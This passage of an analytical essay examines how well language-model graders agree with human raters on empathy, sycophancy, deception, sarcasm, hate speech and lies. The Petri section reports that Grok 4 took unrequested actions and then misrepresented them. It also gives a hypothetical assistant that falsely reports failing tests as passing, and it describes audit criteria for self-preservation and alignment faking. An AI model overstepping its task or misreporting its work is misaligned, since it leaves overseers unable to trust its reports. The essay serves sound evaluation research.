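| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.47–0.56 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62–4.60 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.56–0.76 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08–4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.62–0.79 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46–4.96 |

The point estimates for empathy are almost as good as those for guidance, but the intervals are wider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency on empathy was 0.91, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Badawi and colleagues obtained these intervals by repeatedly resampling the chatbots, so a wide interval means that the result depends heavily on which chatbots were compared. With so few chatbots, a single one that everybody ranks last can be enough to keep the coefficient high.

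All four graders also scored empathy higher than the clinicians did. GPT-4o's average was 4.78, compared with the clinicians' 3.96. Its ICC on empathy was 0.84 for consistency but only 0.29 for absolute agreement, which counts this inflation as error. Inflation looks smaller for safety, but the clinicians' average was already above 4.7, which left little room for higher scores, and o4-mini's average was close to the top of the scale.

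Badawi and colleagues conclude that models are dependable on cognitive qualities, less precise on affective ones and unreliable on safety and relevance, perhaps because they lack clinical expertise. The pattern may instead reflect how much the chatbots differed on each quality, since an ICC falls when there is less variation to detect. The chatbots differed by 1.4 points on guidance, one point on empathy and only half a point on safety (last column of the table), and the consistency figures fall in much the same order.

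Random error is unlikely to be the cause, because averaging over 1,000 conversations removes nearly all of it. The remaining error must come from consistent disagreement about particular chatbots, such as a grader liking one system's style more than the clinicians do. A preference of a tenth of a point would barely change the ranking on guidance but could greatly change the ranking on safety.

The errors on single replies also count against the idea that models are especially weak at grading affective qualities. Badawi and colleagues published mean squared errors that are far too large to describe averages over 1,000 conversations, so they must refer to individual scores. After removing the part of the error that came from graders scoring too high on average, a typical disagreement between grader and clinician was 0.85 to 0.90 points for empathy and 0.93 to 1.06 for guidance. The smaller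 error on empathy doesn't show that empathy is easier to grade, because the clinicians may also have varied less in their empathy scores.

The same figures are a reason for caution about using such a grader on individual conversations. An error of nearly a point on a five-point scale is large, even if it averages out over a thousand conversations. Some of the error surely comes from the clinicians' ratings. They spent 5 to 10 minutes on each conversation and about 80 to 170 hours in all, which is roughly enough time for one reading of each, so the reference rating for a given reply was probably one person's opinion.

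### When experts barely agree

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), a study of counselling in Japanese, shows how little one person's opinion can be worth. Language models played both counsellor and client in 18 sessions about problems at work. Fifteen counselling experts, most with at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions from 1 to 5, with eight to ten ratings per session. The scales came from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons to change. They covered empathy, partnership, overall quality, and how well the counsellor cultivated "change talk" (what the client says in favour of changing) and softened "sustain talk" (what the client says against it).

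The ICC for a single expert's empathy ratings was 0.20. By the ceiling derived earlier, even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with one expert's ratings at only √0.20, or about 0.45.

| Scale | ICC, one expert | Ceiling against one expert | Ceiling against the mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Cultivating change talk | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
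| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

A team that validated an empathy grader against just one of these experts might throw it away over a correlation of 0.40, although a perfect grader would do little better. With nine experts the ceiling is high enough for the test to mean something, except on softening sustain talk. The simulated clients were compliant and rarely resisted, so there was almost no sustain talk to soften, and the experts had little to base a rating on. (The study's own panel figures, 0.79 to 0.84 for the first four scales, are for all fifteen experts. No session had that many, so the last column assumes nine.)

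Kiuchi and colleagues compared the experts' average scores with those of four graders released in 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The graders scored empathy 0.42 to 0.99 points higher than the panel did, and overall quality 1.17 to 1.93 points higher. Noise in individual experts' ratings limits how closely any grader can correlate with them, but it doesn't explain the gap in overall quality because it doesn't lower the panel's average by more than a point.

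Six counselling sessions used GPT-4-turbo with only an instruction to be supportive and encouraging. Another six used the same model with a detailed procedure that required it to reflect the client's words back twice before each question. Some graders disagreed with the experts about which of the two counsellors was better overall.

| Rater | Empathy, bare instruction | Empathy, procedure | Overall, bare instruction | Overall, procedure |
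|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.19 | 3.12 | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.47 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.75 | 3.86 | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.72 | 3.56 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.64 | 3.89 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

Every grader agreed with the experts that the procedure made the counsellor more empathic. But Opus 4.8 rated the sessions with the procedure and those with the bare instruction about the same overall. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated the bare-instruction sessions clearly higher, a reversed ranking that no fixed correction for leniency could repair.

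In one bare-instruction session, a man in his sixties says that his new supervisor is too strict. The counsellor tells him to write down specific examples and talk to colleagues, and he agrees. Nearly everything after that is thanks and encouragement, and the counsellor wishes him good night partway through. The experts criticised the sessions for directiveness and shallow reflection of feelings. The graders' stated reasons often cited a respectful tone, a tidy structure and quick progress towards a plan as strengths, although Opus 4.8's reasons included the experts' concerns more often than the other graders' did. Tone and structure varied along with everything else in these sessions, so the stated reasons don't show whether either one raised the scores. Testing that would require experiments that change only the wording.

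The graders' scores were far more consistent across repeated runs than the experts' scores were with one another. The graders' single-run ICCs for empathy were 0.84 to 0.93. However, three runs of one model aren't three independent judges, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the highest ICCs in the study (0.95, for partnership) but also the largest average distance from the panel.

### Choosing the better of two replies

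Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of leniency because even a generous grader has to choose one reply. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support dialogue, used 300 unfinished conversations, 20 of them written to be emotionally difficult. People and 16 language models each wrote the supporter's next message, and judges chose between pairs of these messages. The human judges had no rubric and were told to pick the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. The model graders, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, had a rubric with five dimensions.

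Across 1,125 comparisons, model graders agreed with people 78.7 per cent of the time, and people agreed with one another 79.5 per cent of the time. The two rates are close even though only one side had seen the rubric. If ties are set aside and the choices are evenly balanced, chance agreement would be about 50 per cent, and 78.7 per cent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57.

Agreement fell to 61.3 per cent, or a kappa of about 0.23, in emotionally ambiguous cases. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since a case counted as ambiguous when the human judges had no clear consensus and the graders' own rankings were mixed. When the graders disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm messages that would fit almost any conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

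That preference matters more than its effect on the average suggests. If one chatbot writes generic sympathy and another responds to what the person said, the graders' errors will all favour the first. Using several graders wouldn't necessarily help. Pairs of graders agreed with each other 85.9 per cent of the time, more than they agreed with people.

Lay judgement seems closer to professional criteria when people compare replies than it did in the crowd's ratings. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, found that participants reliably recognised replies that follow accepted criteria for empathic communication as more expressive of empathy. This supports using such criteria to measure expressed empathy, and it fits the idea that crowd workers differ from experts largely in how generously they use a scale. But the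 participants were judging expression, and a person in trouble might not prefer the reply that readers find more expressive. The same experiment found that people often feel empathy that they fail to express, so the criteria would be a poor measure of what a writer felt.

### Why the results differ

The studies can look contradictory if one reads only their conclusions. Much of the difference comes from what each of them compared.

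| Study | Reference rating | What it compares | Result for empathy or care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Median of three experts | Single conversations | Weighted kappa of 0.60 on "cared for" |
| Badawi and colleagues | Clinicians' averages over 1,000 conversations | About nine sources of replies | ICC of 0.84–0.91 for consistency, 0.29–0.50 for absolute agreement |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Average of eight to ten experts | 18 whole sessions | Scores 0.42–0.99 points too high |
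| *HEART* | People choosing without a rubric | Pairs of replies | 78.7% agreement |

A single grader could produce all four results if it were too generous and made sizeable errors on individual replies. The generosity would lower absolute agreement but wouldn't affect pairwise choices, and the errors would average out over a thousand replies. Generosity is the most consistent finding. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, too, the model's ratings tended to be higher than the experts', though lower than the crowd's.

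Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the variation in agreement between questions to the rubrics. Groh, the senior researcher, said in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." Across the 21 questions, the more experts agreed with each other, the more they tended to agree with Gemini (a correlation of 0.67). Both kinds of agreement were high for questions about visible acts, such as asking the person to say more or giving practical advice.

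That correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and there are exceptions. Experts agreed at only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences, but Gemini could reach 0.59 with their median because a median is steadier than the individual ratings. Ratings of whether a reply dismissed emotions showed the opposite pattern. Each rubric also came with its own conversations, so the design can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the texts. Experts agreed least, on average, on the two sets with conversations of about 75 words, which give a rater less information to judge.

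The Japanese study allows a cleaner comparison because every scale was applied to the same sessions. Every grader's scores were closer to the expert panel's on empathy than on overall quality. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 reversed the experts' ranking of the two GPT-4-turbo counsellors on overall quality, but no grader did so on empathy. This is evidence for asking narrow questions rather than broad ones, although a narrow question still fails if the texts contain nothing to judge it on, as with softening sustain talk.

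Agreement also depends on how much the sampled texts differ in quality. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included conversations from both ends of the scale, which makes high agreement easier. *HEART* included some lopsided pairs, since GPT-5's messages won 86 per cent of their comparisons and the replies from the original dataset won 11 per cent. Kiuchi and colleagues had 18 sessions by model counsellors, all polite and all about work. An expert who can tell a good counsellor from a bad one may have no firm view on which of two competent, slightly bland ones is better. For a narrow set of texts, such as the replies of two similar chatbots, agreement is likely to be lower than *HEART* reports.

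Finally, the choice of statistic can change how much agreement the same ratings appear to show. Many papers treat the experts' median as the right answer and report an F1 score, which combines the share of a grader's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On a seven-point scale, researchers may have to choose a cutoff, the score at which a reply starts to count as, say, making someone feel accepted. Kumar and colleagues found F1 scores from 45 to 94.7 out of 100 for one expert and the crowd on that question, depending on the cutoff. When they treated each of the seven scores as its own category, the F1 score was 16.4. A paper that reported only the most favourable cutoff would make the crowd look excellent on this question, even though its weighted kappa with the experts was 0.18.

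### Agreeing for different reasons

Suppose that in some sample, caring replies tend to be longer, so that length correlates at 0.70 with a perfect judge's ratings of how caring they are. A grader that only counts words, and spreads its scores over the scale as the experts do, would then agree with the median of three experts at about 0.70 × 0.87, or 0.61. Gemini's median was 0.60. Nothing suggests that Gemini was counting words, but the kappa alone can't rule it out. A grader that only counted words would score a company's long, empty apologies too high.

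Simple cues can sometimes explain a high kappa. Gemini's best result, 0.86, was for encouraging elaboration, and a program that counted question marks might do quite well on that. In one of the Reddit conversations, a reply asks, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" A crowd worker rated this as strong exploration of the person's feelings. The experts rated it weak, because it leaves the person who needs support to find it, and the model's ratings of that conversation were in line with theirs. The model may have understood why the reply fell short, or it may have matched the reply to an example in the prompt, which gave a very similar question, about whether there was anyone else the person could talk to, as something not to say. The researchers told the model to respond with only a number, so it gave no reasons for its ratings.

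*HEART* coded the explanations that people and graders gave for their choices, after statistically removing the effects of length, verbosity and position. When the two sides chose the same reply, they also mentioned or omitted the same themes in 68 per cent of cases. However, shared omissions count as matches. If people and graders each mentioned a theme a fifth of the time at random, they would also match in 68 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Without knowing how often each theme came up, one can't tell how much of the overlap is due to chance. A grader's explanation may also not be the reason for its choice.

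Human raters and models can also agree closely because they miss the same flaw. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Groh describes over-validation, in which a chatbot spares someone a hard truth and instead assures them that they made no mistakes and were not to blame. None of the six Lend an Ear questions penalises this. Such a reply validates emotions, gives no advice and keeps the focus on the other person, so an expert and a model that both applied the rubric faithfully could rate it highly and agree perfectly.

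## Agreement with human raters on intent, deception and attitude

Auditors of AI systems penalise over-validation as a form of sycophancy. One of their tools is Petri, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. Anthropic defines sycophancy as putting agreement with the user above accuracy, or giving excessive praise and validation. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the tool's results as neutral.

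A Petri audit starts from a short description of a scenario. One model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the documents and tool results the scenario needs. It talks with the AI system under test, called the target, for up to 30 turns. A third model then grades the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a version in which this grader scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 built-in criteria. For every score above 1, it writes a short justification that cites particular messages.

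Some of the criteria describe an act a reader can look for in the transcript, while others describe a motive. The wording below comes from the documentation of Petri's *Scorer*.

| Criterion | Wording | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tool use | "uses broken tool-use syntax" | Whether the syntax is wrong |
| Input hallucination | "hallucinates inputs it did not actually receive" | Whether the input occurs earlier in the transcript |
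| Sycophancy | "engages in sycophancy at its own initiative" | Whether the praise or agreement was excessive |
| Emotional manipulation | "is emotionally manipulative at its own initiative" | Whether an emotional appeal was an attempt to steer the user |
| Deception | "intentionally deceives its user at its own initiative" | Whether a statement was misleading, and whether the target meant it to be |
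| Self-preservation | "acts inappropriately based on self-preservation motives" | Why the target acted |

Suppose a coding assistant runs tests, gets a report of three failures and tells the user, "All tests pass." The transcript shows that the statement is false, but Petri's criterion for deception also requires the grader to decide whether the assistant meant to mislead the user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids that question by having its grader look for "overselling", in which an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better verified than the transcript indicates.

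Petri's transcripts are still better evidence of deception than most human conversations, because they record what the auditor told the target and what the target did. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. The researchers read the transcripts and found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for, then misrepresented them when questioned. A reader can confirm both the actions and the misrepresentations without knowing why Grok 4 produced them.

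Users can also write their own criteria. An example in the documentation has the grader rate evidence that the target is "pretending to be aligned while harboring misaligned goals". Petri's developers advise these users to read a sample of transcripts and compare the scores with their own judgement, because a grader may interpret a criterion differently than the user intended. That sample should include transcripts with a score of 1. The grader doesn't justify those scores, so a user who checks only the justifications will find false alarms but no missed cases.

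Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends comparing scores between runs rather than relying on their absolute values, because graders are imperfectly calibrated but fairly consistent when the rubric stays the same. The comparison will still be wrong if the grader is biased towards one system's style, as the graders in *HEART* were towards generic warmth.

### Single verdicts and averages

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared model graders with human raters on several qualities close to Petri's. Contreras gave 20 everyday prompts to 25 language models, five times each, for a total of 2,500 responses. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses, but none graded models from its own developer. 151 crowd workers rated 300 of the responses, with about three workers per response.

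People and graders rated the same five qualities from 1 to 5. Guardedness meant being cautious and tending to refuse ambiguous requests. Deference meant keeping to the user's instructions and withholding judgement. Verbosity meant adding unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers, responsiveness meant adapting to the user, and boldness meant giving original, opinionated answers.

| Quality | Among people, ICC | Among graders, ICC | People and graders on single responses, ICC | People and graders on model averages, correlation |
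|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

On single responses, the correlation between people's average rating and the graders' ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. A correlation of 0.14 means that the graders' scores account for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

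Disagreement among the crowd workers explains only part of this gap. The ICCs for people describe the average of their ratings, so a perfect grader would correlate with that average at about 0.45 for deference and 0.66 for guardedness, by the ceiling derived earlier. The actual graders reached about nine-tenths of that maximum on guardedness but only a third on deference. They also disagreed with one another about deference. Contreras suggests this may be because what counts as deferring depends on conversational norms. Even the 0.60 correlation may overstate agreement in ordinary use, because Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of the graders' scores.

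Petri's criteria include refusing harmless requests, which resembles guardedness, and sycophancy, which overlaps with deference. Given these results, a grader that does well on refusals may not do well on sycophancy.

Agreement rose when Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, to 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference. Each average covers about twelve responses, so errors on individual responses partly cancel. Suppose people and a grader agree exactly on how deferential each model is on average, but their views on which of a model's responses are more deferential than usual are unrelated. If differences between models make up a share $b$ of the variation in single ratings, the correlation for single responses and for averages of $n$ responses is

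$$r_1 = b, \qquad r_n = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)/n}$$

With $b = 0.10$ and $n = 12$, the correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.57. This grader can rank models fairly well, but it cannot tell a single model's more deferential responses from its less deferential ones.

Petri's users need accurate averages and accurate scores for individual transcripts. Anthropic averaged scores over 362 transcripts for each model it compared, but auditors also use the scores to find the most concerning transcripts for people to read. Good agreement on averages doesn't show that the scores identify the right transcripts. The agreement on averages is also uncertain, because it is based on only 25 models. When Contreras used the graders' scores for all 2,500 responses, the correlation for guardedness was 0.63, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.18 to 0.84.

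When rating verbosity, the graders seem to have relied heavily on length. Their average ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

The models' self-reports aren't a better reference. Contreras had each model answer a questionnaire about its own behaviour 30 times. On average, the answers correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of what the models did. On responsiveness, they correlated more strongly with the graders' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), but the difference was only just significant, and this was one of several possible comparisons. If the difference is real, the graders' ratings and the models' self-reports may reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and a researcher who checked one against the other could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

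### Sarcasm and irony

Sarcasm is a convenient test of intent in human writing because the speaker means something other than what the words state. Early results were poor. SarcasmBench, a 2024 benchmark, compared eleven large language models with eight smaller ones. GPT-4 was the best of the large models, but according to *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the large models did worse than smaller models trained on labelled examples.

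*Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could tell sarcastic from sincere lines in transcripts of television comedies. The model's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of line, was 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what current graders can do.

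More recent studies show how much human labels depend on what raters could see and hear. For *MMSD3.0* (2025), graduate students labelled texts with accompanying images and could search online for background. Their kappa was 0.82. For *ProSarc* (2026), two people listened to 50 clips that a sarcasm-detection program had been unsure about, and their kappa was 0.34. A third person, who also saw the video, judged 12 clips sarcastic that both listeners had called sincere, including one where the clue was an airline agent's polite smile.

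A transcript doesn't even include tone of voice. If the people who labelled the comedy lines had watched them being performed, GPT-4o may have made some of its errors because it lacked evidence they had, rather than because it read the lines poorly. Some kinds of sarcasm are also hard for people who have the evidence. In *Sarc7* (2025), trained annotators sorted sarcastic lines into seven types and had the most trouble with the deadpan, polite and brooding ones. Agreement between the majority label of four annotators and the label of a fifth was 0.67, measured by kappa.

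A grader can miss signals in a text because its developers tested it on other kinds of English. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), switching from Standard English to Pidgin in Nigerian public discourse can itself mark a remark as sarcastic, and the usual benchmarks don't cover this. A grader could understand every word of such a remark and still miss the sarcasm.

In none of these studies did the researchers ask the speaker. *iSarcasm*, in which people labelled their own tweets, remains unusual in that respect.

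### Coded hostility and quoted hate

Irony can also disguise hostility. It accounts for about an eighth of the examples in Latent Hatred, a collection of implicitly hateful posts, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). The largest class, about a quarter, is "white grievance", which presents white people as victims. Background knowledge can help a grader recognise such posts, but only if it is relevant. For a post about Trump seeking visas for foreign workers, an automatic tool explained trumps in card games.

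In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether social media posts showed any of six mechanisms of hostility between groups. Their mean kappa was 0.64 before they discussed their disagreements. The researchers excluded the cases that discussion didn't resolve, so the final 600 test items are probably easier to judge than ordinary posts.

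Because hostile posts are rare, the researchers also used GPT-5 to find candidates, which people then confirmed. This can make GPT-5, or a grader like it, look better than it is. If a model recognises 60 of every 100 hostile posts, and a test includes only the hostile posts it flagged, it will appear to recognise all of them. The effect should be smaller here because the annotators also labelled posts that GPT-5 had marked as not hostile.

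Hateful words can also appear in a text that isn't hostile. Someone who writes "'Women don't belong in this lab' is a disgraceful thing to say" is quoting the words to object to them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts. HateCheck's creators built each text to be hateful or not under a stated definition, so the labels don't depend on guessing what a stranger meant.

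All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful texts and on other texts) above 0.95. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate in order to challenge it, or 16 per cent. It flagged one for a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation", so it had apparently recognised the quotation but applied the wrong standard. These texts make up less than 5 per cent of HateCheck, so the errors barely affect the overall score, but they would matter more in a study of people who speak out against abuse, where such texts would be common.

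GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 13 non-hateful texts about Black people as hateful. Eight of them contained slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and the same words would have been hostile from another speaker.

The models also inferred different intentions from otherwise identical sentences about different groups. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Its rationales contained a similar contrast for 22 of 30 sentence patterns. The stated rationales may not be the real cause of the verdicts, but the verdicts did differ when only the group changed.

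Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, and the change could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4 no longer flagged 13 statements it had flagged before, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list.

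All four models disagreed with HateCheck's labels in 26 cases, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Most of these cases were insults to individuals, such as "You are human garbage", which the models labeled hateful and HateCheck labels non-hateful. The models seem to have interpreted the text correctly but applied a broader definition of hate.

### Lies with a known answer

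Researchers can sometimes establish which statements are deceptive. They can show people a video, tell some of them to describe it falsely, and compare each statement with the video.

An answer key is especially valuable here because people are poor at spotting lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reviews research showing that laypeople do no better than chance, that police experience doesn't help much, and that people tend to assume others are telling the truth. Suppose half of a set of statements are lies, human raters are right half the time, and a grader is right three-quarters of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the grader and the raters will agree on half of the statements (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5), which is a kappa of zero. A validation study that used these raters as its reference would reject the grader, even though it was much more accurate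 than they were.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 automatic classifiers of human statements. Average accuracy was 74.4 per cent when half the statements were lies. When 90 per cent of the statements belonged to one class, predicted accuracy was 83.6 per cent, lower than the 90 per cent achieved by always choosing the larger class.

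Methods in which people code statements by hand detect deception with about 70 per cent accuracy, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that all approaches have a ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent. Some limit is plausible, since a liar and a mistaken speaker can use the same words. The exact figure is less certain, because poor datasets could also lower accuracy.

Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training, were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical models. Smaller language models trained for the task were 3.5 points more accurate than the statistical ones. However, only 12 of the reports in this analysis tested large language models, and the literature search ended in March 2025, so the analysis doesn't cover the models of 2026.

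Many of the answer keys were also weak. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, only 36 used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. In another 110, researchers typically assigned people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check whether they complied. In another 75, they inferred which statements were lies, for example from court decisions or readers' impressions.

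A quarter of the reports used collections of reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and paid crowd workers wrote the fake ones. A classifier can separate these using differences between the two groups of writers that have nothing to do with lying. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points when researchers trained and tested a classifier on different datasets, and in some studies it fell to chance on a new topic.

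*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which accuracy was only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80 per cent for statements from real trials. If the trial labels came from court decisions, a grader could match them by responding to whatever persuaded the court, so the trial result may be the weakest evidence of the three that a grader can detect lies. The paper also reports that giving the model a persona, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

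### Compared with the evidence on empathy

Researchers have published far more on detecting lies than on grading empathy, but most of the work on lies concerns classifiers trained on a particular dataset. The few studies of empathy tested general models with a rubric, which is how researchers now use model graders. Among studies of attitudes such as deference, the one by Contreras is closest to that design, but its reference ratings came from crowd workers rather than from experts, as in the main empathy studies.

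Human ratings are also stronger evidence for expressed care, which readers can see in the words, than for intent, which they have to guess. If a grader and a reader agree that a statement is deceptive, both may only be responding to features commonly associated with lying. *iSarcasm* and the tasks with verifiable lies provide an independent record of what the writer meant or whether the statement was true. HateCheck's sentences were written to fit a chosen meaning, but they don't express anyone's real intent.

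Petri's users could create a similar record by instructing a target to mislead the user about a particular fact, then checking whether the deception score rises. They would still need to interpret the result carefully. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tested detectors that use a model's internal activity rather than its text, points out that role-play complicates what it means for a model to believe something. A model that states a falsehood while playing a character who believes it may not be lying. Petri's criterion also covers deception "at its own initiative", which may look different from deception on instruction.

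## Experiments that change the wording or the meaning

In a rewording experiment, a researcher changes either the wording or the meaning of a text, holds the other fixed, and checks how the score changes. For example, the researcher might instruct a target model to mislead a user and check whether its deception score rises. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct score for any text, only which way the score should move. By Chen and colleagues' standard, a valid grader should give the same score when only the wording changes and a different score when the meaning changes.

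Testing only changes in wording, or only changes in meaning, can mislead. A grader that gives every reply a 4 will pass any test that changes only the wording, and one that just counts words will pass a test that changes the meaning if the uncaring versions happen to be shorter.

### Four replies to one message

Suppose the woman who lost her job after eleven years gets four replies. Two offer to come round, and two ask for a favour. One reply in each pair opens with a warm sentence, which is the same in both pairs. A grader scores each reply from 1 to 10.

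| | Warm words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Oh, I'm so sorry, my heart breaks for you. I'll be there at six. Have you eaten?" Score: 9 | "I'll be there at six. Have you eaten?" Score: 6 |
| No care | "Oh, I'm so sorry, my heart breaks for you. Can you still drive me to the airport on Friday?" Score: 7 | "Can you still drive me to the airport on Friday?" Score: 2 |

The effect of meaning is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two columns. The effect of wording is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two rows.

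$$\text{meaning} = \frac{(9-7)+(6-2)}{2} = 3 \qquad\qquad \text{wording} = \frac{(9-6)+(7-2)}{2} = 4$$

This grader's scores depend more on wording than on meaning. It ranks the warmly worded request for a lift above the plainly worded offer to come over. A caring meaning adds four points to the plain replies but only two to the warm ones, so the grader would be least useful for comparing chatbots whose replies are all warm.

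The sizes of the two effects, 3 points for meaning and 4 for wording, depend on the sentences chosen. A crueller reply in the bottom row would have raised the effect of meaning, and a more gushing opening would have raised the effect of wording. The opening also adds nine words, so part of its four points may come from length. Testing a neutral opening of the same length would show how much. A real experiment would also need many such messages, and each reply would need to be graded several times because some graders give the same text different scores on different runs.

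### Paraphrased, reformatted and inverted responses

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source suite, built at the research institute RAND, that automates both kinds of experiment. It uses a language model to rewrite responses. Some rewrites, such as paraphrases and layout changes (blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), shouldn't affect the score, but inversions should, because they make the response break the rubric or otherwise reverse the correct label. The suite also sends the grader unchanged duplicates.

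They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. In two of the three tasks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, the grader mostly gives a yes-or-no verdict on safety. In the third, PERSUADE, it scores a school essay from 1 to 6. A grader failed an item if its verdict didn't match the expected one.

| Change to the response | Failures, FORTRESS | Failures, HarmBench | Failures, PERSUADE |
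|---|---|---|---|
| None (duplicates) | 17% | 32% | 63% |
| Layout, three tests | 18–28% | 38–50% | 48–65% |
| Paraphrase | 43% | 28% | 40% |
| Inverted meaning | 50% | 37% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm graders' performance more than paraphrases do, but the results on unaltered duplicates cast doubt on this. On PERSUADE, graders failed 63 per cent of the time on unaltered essays, so their failures on reformatted essays can't be attributed to the reformatting. They did better on paraphrased essays than on unaltered ones, probably by chance. Each task had only 10 to 16 items, and a grader that passes six out of ten could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent.

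The FORTRESS result looks more like a real effect. Failures rose from 17 per cent on duplicates to 43 per cent on paraphrases, and the graders got half the inversions wrong, the rate expected from guessing. Some of the inversions may have been faulty, because GPT-4o mini wrote them and human reviewers accepted every rewrite for these three tasks without editing any.

The reviewers had to do much more on a fourth task, AgentHarm, in which graders look for violations in transcripts of AI agents. They edited 14 of the 16 transcripts into which a model had tried to insert a violation, mainly because its safety training interfered. Claude Opus 4.5, which stood in for Sonnet on this task, missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 corrected transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. Both were right 81 per cent of the time, so the difference between them shows only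 when the two kinds of error are counted separately.

### Rewording the grader's instructions

A score can also depend on how the researcher phrases the question. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 graders 880 items, each under two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated the instructions unchanged so they could subtract the disagreement due to random variation.

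Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a grader gives answer $k$ under the first and the second wording. Two runs with the first wording agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs with the second agree with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run of each agrees with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. The agreement lost to rewording is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k^2 - \sum_k p_k q_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

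This loss can't be negative, and in a large enough study even the slightest difference between the two wordings will make it detectable, so only its size is informative.

| Task | Answers | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary? | 1–5 | 18.1 points |
| Is this statement accurate? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
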